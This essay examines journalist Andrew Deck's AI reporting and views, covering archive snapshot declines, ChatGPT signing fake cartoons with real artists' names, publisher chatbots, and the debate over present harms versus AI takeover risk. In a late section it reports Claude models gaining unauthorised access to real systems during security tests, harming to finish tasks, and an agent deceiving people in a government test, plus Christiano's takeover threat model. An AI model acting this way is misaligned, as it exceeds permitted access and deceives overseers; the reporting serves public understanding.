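The comparison is fair because the two periods differ in length by only three days. Each homepage averaged about 89 snapshots a day before the drop and 11 after it. Eleven a day would be enough for many purposes if they were evenly spread, but the average doesn't show whether some sites went unrecorded for weeks. Deck and Tameez published their data, so others could look for such gaps.

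Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, confirmed the drop and blamed it on "a breakdown in some specific archiving projects in May", which had reduced the number of archives for some sites. This explanation fits the timing of the drop and doesn't involve AI.

Homepages matter because they show what an organisation chose to promote on a given day. In 2018, Donald Trump accused Google of not promoting his State of the Union address on its homepage, and Google used a saved copy to prove him wrong, according to beSpacific's *Wayback Machine’s snapshots of news homepages plummet*. Deck's discovery about Newsweek's policy had also depended on the Wayback Machine.

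In January 2026 Nieman Lab reported that large publishers, including The Guardian and The New York Times, were blocking the Internet Archive from their sites because they feared AI companies would take their articles from it to use as training data. More than 340 local news outlets later restricted access too, according to FeedBagel's *Over 340 local news outlets block Internet Archive's Wayback Machine*, though no publisher had confirmed that an AI company had taken articles this way. "This absolutely sucks. It's also rational," J. Emory Parker, a data editor at Stat, said in Nieman Lab's newsletter.

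Publishers have good reason to protect work they hope to license. But the loss to historians and reporters is certain, even though scraping through the archive is so far only suspected.

### Real signatures on fake cartoons

Deck's biggest story of the second half of 2026 was about cartoons. In August, after the deaths of Dolly Parton and the actor Tim Curry, a drawing of the two entering heaven together went viral. It was signed "BLOPER", the signature of New Yorker cartoonist Brendan Loper, but Loper hadn't drawn it. A Parton fan had asked ChatGPT for "a New Yorker-style cartoon" and posted the result on Facebook, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT keeps signing fake New Yorker cartoons with real artists' names* (2026).

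Before looking at what AI tools had taken from cartoonists, Deck had written about whether any working cartoonists found such tools useful. According to The Daily Cartoonist, he raised that question in spring 2025, after OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator.

Deck searched online forums and found dozens of ChatGPT images with the signatures of New Yorker cartoonists such as Emily Flake and Harry Bliss. He then asked ChatGPT for cartoons himself and got more signatures, including those of George Booth and Saul Steinberg, who are both dead. In all, he documented the signatures of more than 15 cartoonists, a figure that The Daily Cartoonist's *AI Now Scraping Signatures As Well As Cartoonists’ Styles* (2026) quotes from his article.

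His own tests are important because they show that ChatGPT produced some of the signatures itself, whereas anyone could have added a signature to an image on a forum. The tests don't show how often this happened, and the share of ChatGPT's cartoons with a real name on them can't be calculated from the number of cartoonists affected.

Loper told Deck that his signature was a "certificate of authenticity". He already knew that AI companies were using his work for training, but he minded the forged signature more. He said it felt like "a violation of my personhood". *ChatGPT Caught Putting Signatures of Real Cartoonists on AI-Generated Comics* (Landymore, 2026) also quotes this remark. A forged signature can mislead people because cartoons circulate online without their original context, and the signature may be the only thing that shows who drew them.

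OpenAI declined to explain how its models had learned the signatures. After Deck contacted the company, ChatGPT began showing a warning when users asked for New Yorker-style cartoons. But when he published the story, ChatGPT was still putting real cartoonists' names on some generic cartoons. The change apparently flagged requests that mentioned the magazine but did not remove what the model had learned.

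The New Yorker was in an awkward position because its owner, Condé Nast, had signed a licensing deal with OpenAI in 2024. Deck checked the magazine's contracts with its cartoonists and asked about the deal, whose terms are secret. A spokesperson said the company had never let any language model developer train on its cartoons, and that its standard freelance contracts didn't allow such licensing.

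The signatures are strong evidence that OpenAI trained its models on signed cartoons, since a model would be very unlikely to produce so many real ones by chance. They don't show that the cartoons came from Condé Nast, because OpenAI could have collected them from blogs and social media, where copies are widespread.

It is unclear whether the cartoonists have a legal remedy. Landymore points to Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty largely lost that case in a British court in 2025. A cartoonist might have a stronger argument about a forged name than about an imitated style.

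### Chatbots, readers and the "traffic apocalypse"

Several news organisations have built their own chatbots. The Washington Post released one about climate, and the San Francisco Chronicle released one about the city's food. In 2024 Deck interviewed Vineet Khosla, the Post's technology chief, who defended a bot that sometimes replied that it didn't know the answer. According to Nieman Lab, Khosla said this might be a "failure mode" for Google but was a success for the Post.

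By September 2025 Deck doubted that readers wanted these products. He cited a survey by the University of Minnesota and the Poynter Institute in which many Americans said they had no interest in getting information from news organisations through AI tools. Publishers kept building the products. Survey answers don't always match what people go on to use, so figures on how many readers returned to the chatbots would be better evidence.

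Readers may also avoid a newspaper's chatbot but still ask ChatGPT about the news. Deck thought this was the more serious problem. ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results, can use a publisher's reporting to answer a question without the reader visiting its site. The publisher then loses a chance to earn the advertising or subscription money that pays for reporting.

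People in the industry had begun to talk of a "traffic apocalypse". Deck told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative he wasn't sure that this had "been borne out in the numbers quite yet", because much of the evidence available in September 2025 was anecdotal. He still thought the concern was valid and urgent.

A fall in visits alone would not show that AI was responsible, because traffic also drops when Google changes its rankings or when a big news event ends. The most useful evidence would compare how many people clicked through to a news site from similar searches with and without an AI summary, and would include several years of search visits to the same publishers.

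The business has not become safer since he spoke. In November 2026 executives at McClatchy, a 169-year-old American newspaper company, told employees that the local journalism it had long depended on was no longer a viable business model. *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI* (Keierleber, 2026) describes the company's plan. But the executives were talking about the whole business, and newspapers were losing money to the internet long before AI Overviews. Their statement shows how vulnerable local publishers are to losing more search traffic, but not how much traffic they have already lost to AI.

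## His views on AI harm, safety and prediction

Deck has stated two opinions that go beyond his reporting. In a September 2025 book review, he argued that the most pressing dangers of AI are harms already happening. In an interview the same month, he said that reporters should spend less effort predicting AI's future. Both opinions favour evidence about the present, but each needs its own argument, because a reporter can have good reasons to avoid forecasting even if the worst dangers lie ahead.

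### What Hao argues and what Deck adds

In *The True Threat of OpenAI*, Deck (2025) reviewed *Empire of AI*, a history of OpenAI by the technology journalist Karen Hao. Hao interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees and executives, and reported on AI in half a dozen countries. She argues that OpenAI behaves like a colonial empire, using utopian promises to justify growth that takes labour and natural resources from poorer countries to enrich a few companies and people in the United States.

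Hao traces this behaviour to the pursuit of scale. OpenAI relied on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used in training. Deck overstates the gains when he writes that increasing these "will proportionally improve" performance. Returns diminish, so each further gain takes a much larger increase in resources. This supports Hao's case, since a company that depends on scaling will keep needing far more data and bigger data centres.

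Her evidence on labour includes the case of Mophat Okinyi, a data worker in Nairobi. In 2021 he reviewed sexual material that OpenAI's models had generated, so that the company could train a filter to block it. He had to review 15,000 items a month for less than $13 a day, and he became depressed. Deck, who had reported on data workers himself, treats this as the strongest part of the book.

Deck calls Hao's imperial argument "compellingly argued" but says it is "often relegated to the background" while she returns to corporate drama in San Francisco. He also thinks she spends little time on recent history. He adds that companies such as Facebook had already signed up huge numbers of people in countries that brought in little revenue, without paying for the safety measures needed to protect them. He links this to Facebook's part in atrocities in Myanmar and Ethiopia.

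The comparison draws on his old beat, social media and trust and safety, and is useful because it suggests that much of the problem comes from a business model older than generative AI. But he makes it quickly, and his list of harms also includes the exploitation of migrant workers in Amazon's Saudi warehouses, a labour abuse that has little to do with how a platform protects its users.

### From present harms to AI safety

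At the end of the review Deck draws a conclusion about AI safety. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI companies are already harming workers and communities.
2. These harms result from the pursuit of scale.
3. If companies keep scaling, the harms will get worse.
4. The danger from superintelligent AI is only theoretical.
5. Therefore the most pressing dangers are the present ones, and "AI safety" should not be discussed "in terms of hypotheticals".

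Okinyi's case and others like it are good evidence that the harms exist, but scale only partly explains them. Scaling creates demand for data work, but companies don't have to pay $13 a day for it, and OpenAI could have kept scaling and paid more. Hao seems to accept this, since fair wages are among her remedies. Science News' *Does the AI industry operate like a modern colonial empire?* calls her plan for change "a little rudimentary", while Deck reports her remedies without assessing them.

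The claim that the harms will get worse is a prediction. It may well be right, but Deck can't consistently rule out hypotheticals while relying on this one.

The largest gap in the argument is that the reality of present harms doesn't establish that they are more pressing than future ones. Urgency also depends on how bad a danger would be, how likely it is, and how long people would need to prevent it. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to critics who wanted to set existential risk aside, argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. On that principle, Deck would have to show that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely, not just call it theoretical.

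Hao does offer a reason to think so in Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, where she said she didn't believe AI would ever develop agency of its own. If she is right, an AI system can't decide to seize power, and the main dangers come from the people who build and use it. Deck doesn't make this argument in the review, though his conclusion depends on something like it.

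People also do not have to choose between the two kinds of danger. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of existing AI can make other existential risks worse. If so, reducing present harms would also reduce future ones.

### The water figure

After Deck's review appeared, Hao corrected one of the book's most striking numbers. She had written that a data centre Google proposed in Cerrillos, near Santiago, Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the area's roughly 88,000 residents. Masley (2025), in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, calculated that her figures implied each resident used only about 0.2 litres a day, far less than a person needs to drink.

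Hao (2025) published the correction in December. A Chilean government document had labelled cubic metres as litres, which made the residents' water use look a thousand times too small. Google had told the government that the centre could use 169 litres a second, or 5.33 billion litres a year. That is about 1.05 times the 5.10 billion litres the residents used in 2019.

Even that compares the residents' actual use with the most Google could have drawn. A Google site in Oregon with a similar permit used about a fifth of its limit, according to Masley. Hao kept the higher figure because there was no agreed way to adjust it down.

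She also changed a sentence that said the whole AI industry could "consume" 1.1 trillion to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. The correct word was "use", because power stations return most of the water they withdraw. According to the study she cited, only about a tenth of the total would evaporate.

Deck's review gives no water figures, so neither correction contradicts it. But it depends on the broader claim that data centres threaten drinking water in dry regions. Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell, partly supports that claim in a WIRED article republished by Undark (2025). He said water wasn't a nationwide crisis in the United States, but AI data centres would be "a big problem" in places already short of it.

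More seriously, the review was out of date. Deck mentions a lawsuit over the water use of a Google data centre proposed near Montevideo, but not what happened next. In 2024 Uruguay approved a smaller, air-cooled version, which BNamericas reported would eliminate water consumption. In Chile, Google said it would switch to air cooling too, according to Semafor, and it halted the project after a court told it to reconsider the effects of climate change. The dispute is not over, because companies have built or planned more than a dozen other data centres around Santiago.

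These two cases don't fit Deck's statement that the harms of AI "have already arrived". Residents got Google to change its plans by objecting to a hypothetical harm, water use that had been estimated but hadn't happened yet.

### The case for worrying about catastrophe

People who fear an AI takeover don't see it as a remote thought experiment either. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped introduce reinforcement learning from human feedback, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. In the opening lecture, he said that people should not treat the risk as "an abstract discussion". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the lecture at length.

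Christiano used "takeover" to mean that AI systems with goals of their own would control what happens on Earth, and a person would be as powerless to stop them as to stop the US military. He put the chance of this within three years at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continued as fast as possible. On a podcast a week later, he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

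One of his reasons is the recent pace of progress. As BetaKit reported in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argued that AI had produced more advances in mathematics in October 2026 than were made in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning research sped up in the same way. AI could then design better AI, which could speed up progress again.

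The other reason is that developers can't be sure what goals their systems are pursuing. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosts the lectures, said that training a system to give answers people like doesn't ensure that it pursues the goals its developers intended. He also said, according to Field (2026) in *'Sock puppets'*, that nature has few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one.

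Christiano's percentages are personal judgements, since there are no past takeovers to calculate a rate from. The results in mathematics are strong evidence that AI can improve very quickly at research. They are weaker evidence about machine learning, which Christiano called "messier" and more limited by computing power. They also don't show what goals a more capable system would have.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The company concluded that the models tended to explain away signs that the systems were real and were willing to cause harm to finish a task.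 Its checks before release had given no indication of anything so severe.

Anthropic also found that the models never pursued goals beyond the assigned task, never worked with other agents and never hid what they had done. Christiano described a separate case, from a British government test, in which a Claude agent did deceive people who stood in its way.

These incidents show that capable AI systems can do harm that their developer neither intended nor foresaw, a possibility that was easier to dismiss as theoretical in September 2025. They don't show that a takeover is likely, but they do make Deck's division hard to apply, because each is both a present harm and evidence about a possible larger one.

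### Does talk of catastrophe distract people?

Critics of existential-risk talk often say it distracts from present harms. Deck doesn't make this argument in the review, but holding that view would explain why he objects to how people discuss safety as well as to their priorities.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the idea in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

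Headlines about AI catastrophes made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the last. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment, ratings of AI's capability to cause them rose by 0.18 points.

The best evidence that catastrophe headlines distract from immediate harms came from the second experiment, where they lowered the rated impact of those harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After adjustment for the large number of tests, the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). The effect did not appear in the larger third experiment.

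This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or job losses. It can't show what years of such coverage would do, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments also leave open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Nor can they show how such coverage affects what else gets reported, because the researchers chose which headlines people saw. In a newsroom, an editor who assigns a reporter to existential risk from AI has one fewer to cover data workers.

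Another version of the complaint is about money. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* accepts that existential risks deserve some attention, but argues that the way rich countries talk about them encourages investment at the expense of the Global South. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT set off both the investment boom and the fear of existential risk. That seems more plausible, since investors could see how many people were using ChatGPT.

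### Reporting and forecasting

Deck told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that AI coverage contained "a lot of shallow crystal ball forecasting" and that he had set out to document how newsrooms were really using AI. He believed that hype and fear reinforce each other, and that technology companies often encourage the cycle because it helps market their products. He hoped journalists could break out of it but wasn't sure they could.

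This is a sensible rule for one reporter's beat, but it has held up less well as a guide to how seriously to take predictions. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public were among those who underestimated AI most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

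Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher didn't expect AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

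Company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd found that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Deck may be right that companies profit from bold predictions, but a reader who dismissed the predictions for that reason would have been less accurate than one who believed them. Marketing also doesn't explain Christiano's warnings well. He sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, but he wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft.

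Todd's results have limits. He had long argued that AI would advance quickly, and the forecasts most people got wrong were about test scores and revenue. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Deck was also right when he doubted in 2023 that outsourced workers faced sudden mass displacement.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) points the other way. It marks four of five settled predictions as missed, including Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete. But the sample is tiny and the site deliberately picks the loudest claims, so Todd's comparison is better evidence about forecasters in general.

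Reporting confined to the present can miss how fast things are changing, and it can become outdated quickly, as Rest of World's 2023 test of ChatGPT did. It can also come too late to help, because a community that waits for proof of harm can't object to a data centre before a company builds it. Deck doesn't follow his own rule strictly. He called the loss of search traffic urgent before he was sure the numbers showed it.

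Deck's complaint about shallow forecasting still applies to some coverage of the Hinton Lectures. The line under Wells's headline attributes to Christiano the claim that AI "will probably kill most of us". In the passages Wells quotes, Christiano gave roughly even odds of a takeover if development continued at full speed, and said it was "reasonably likely" that many people would die if one happened. That is still alarming, but it is a weaker and more conditional claim. Field introduces Christiano as formerly of OpenAI but leaves out his seat on the foundation's board. Deck wants readers to judge who might benefit from a prediction, and they would need to know about that seat to do so.
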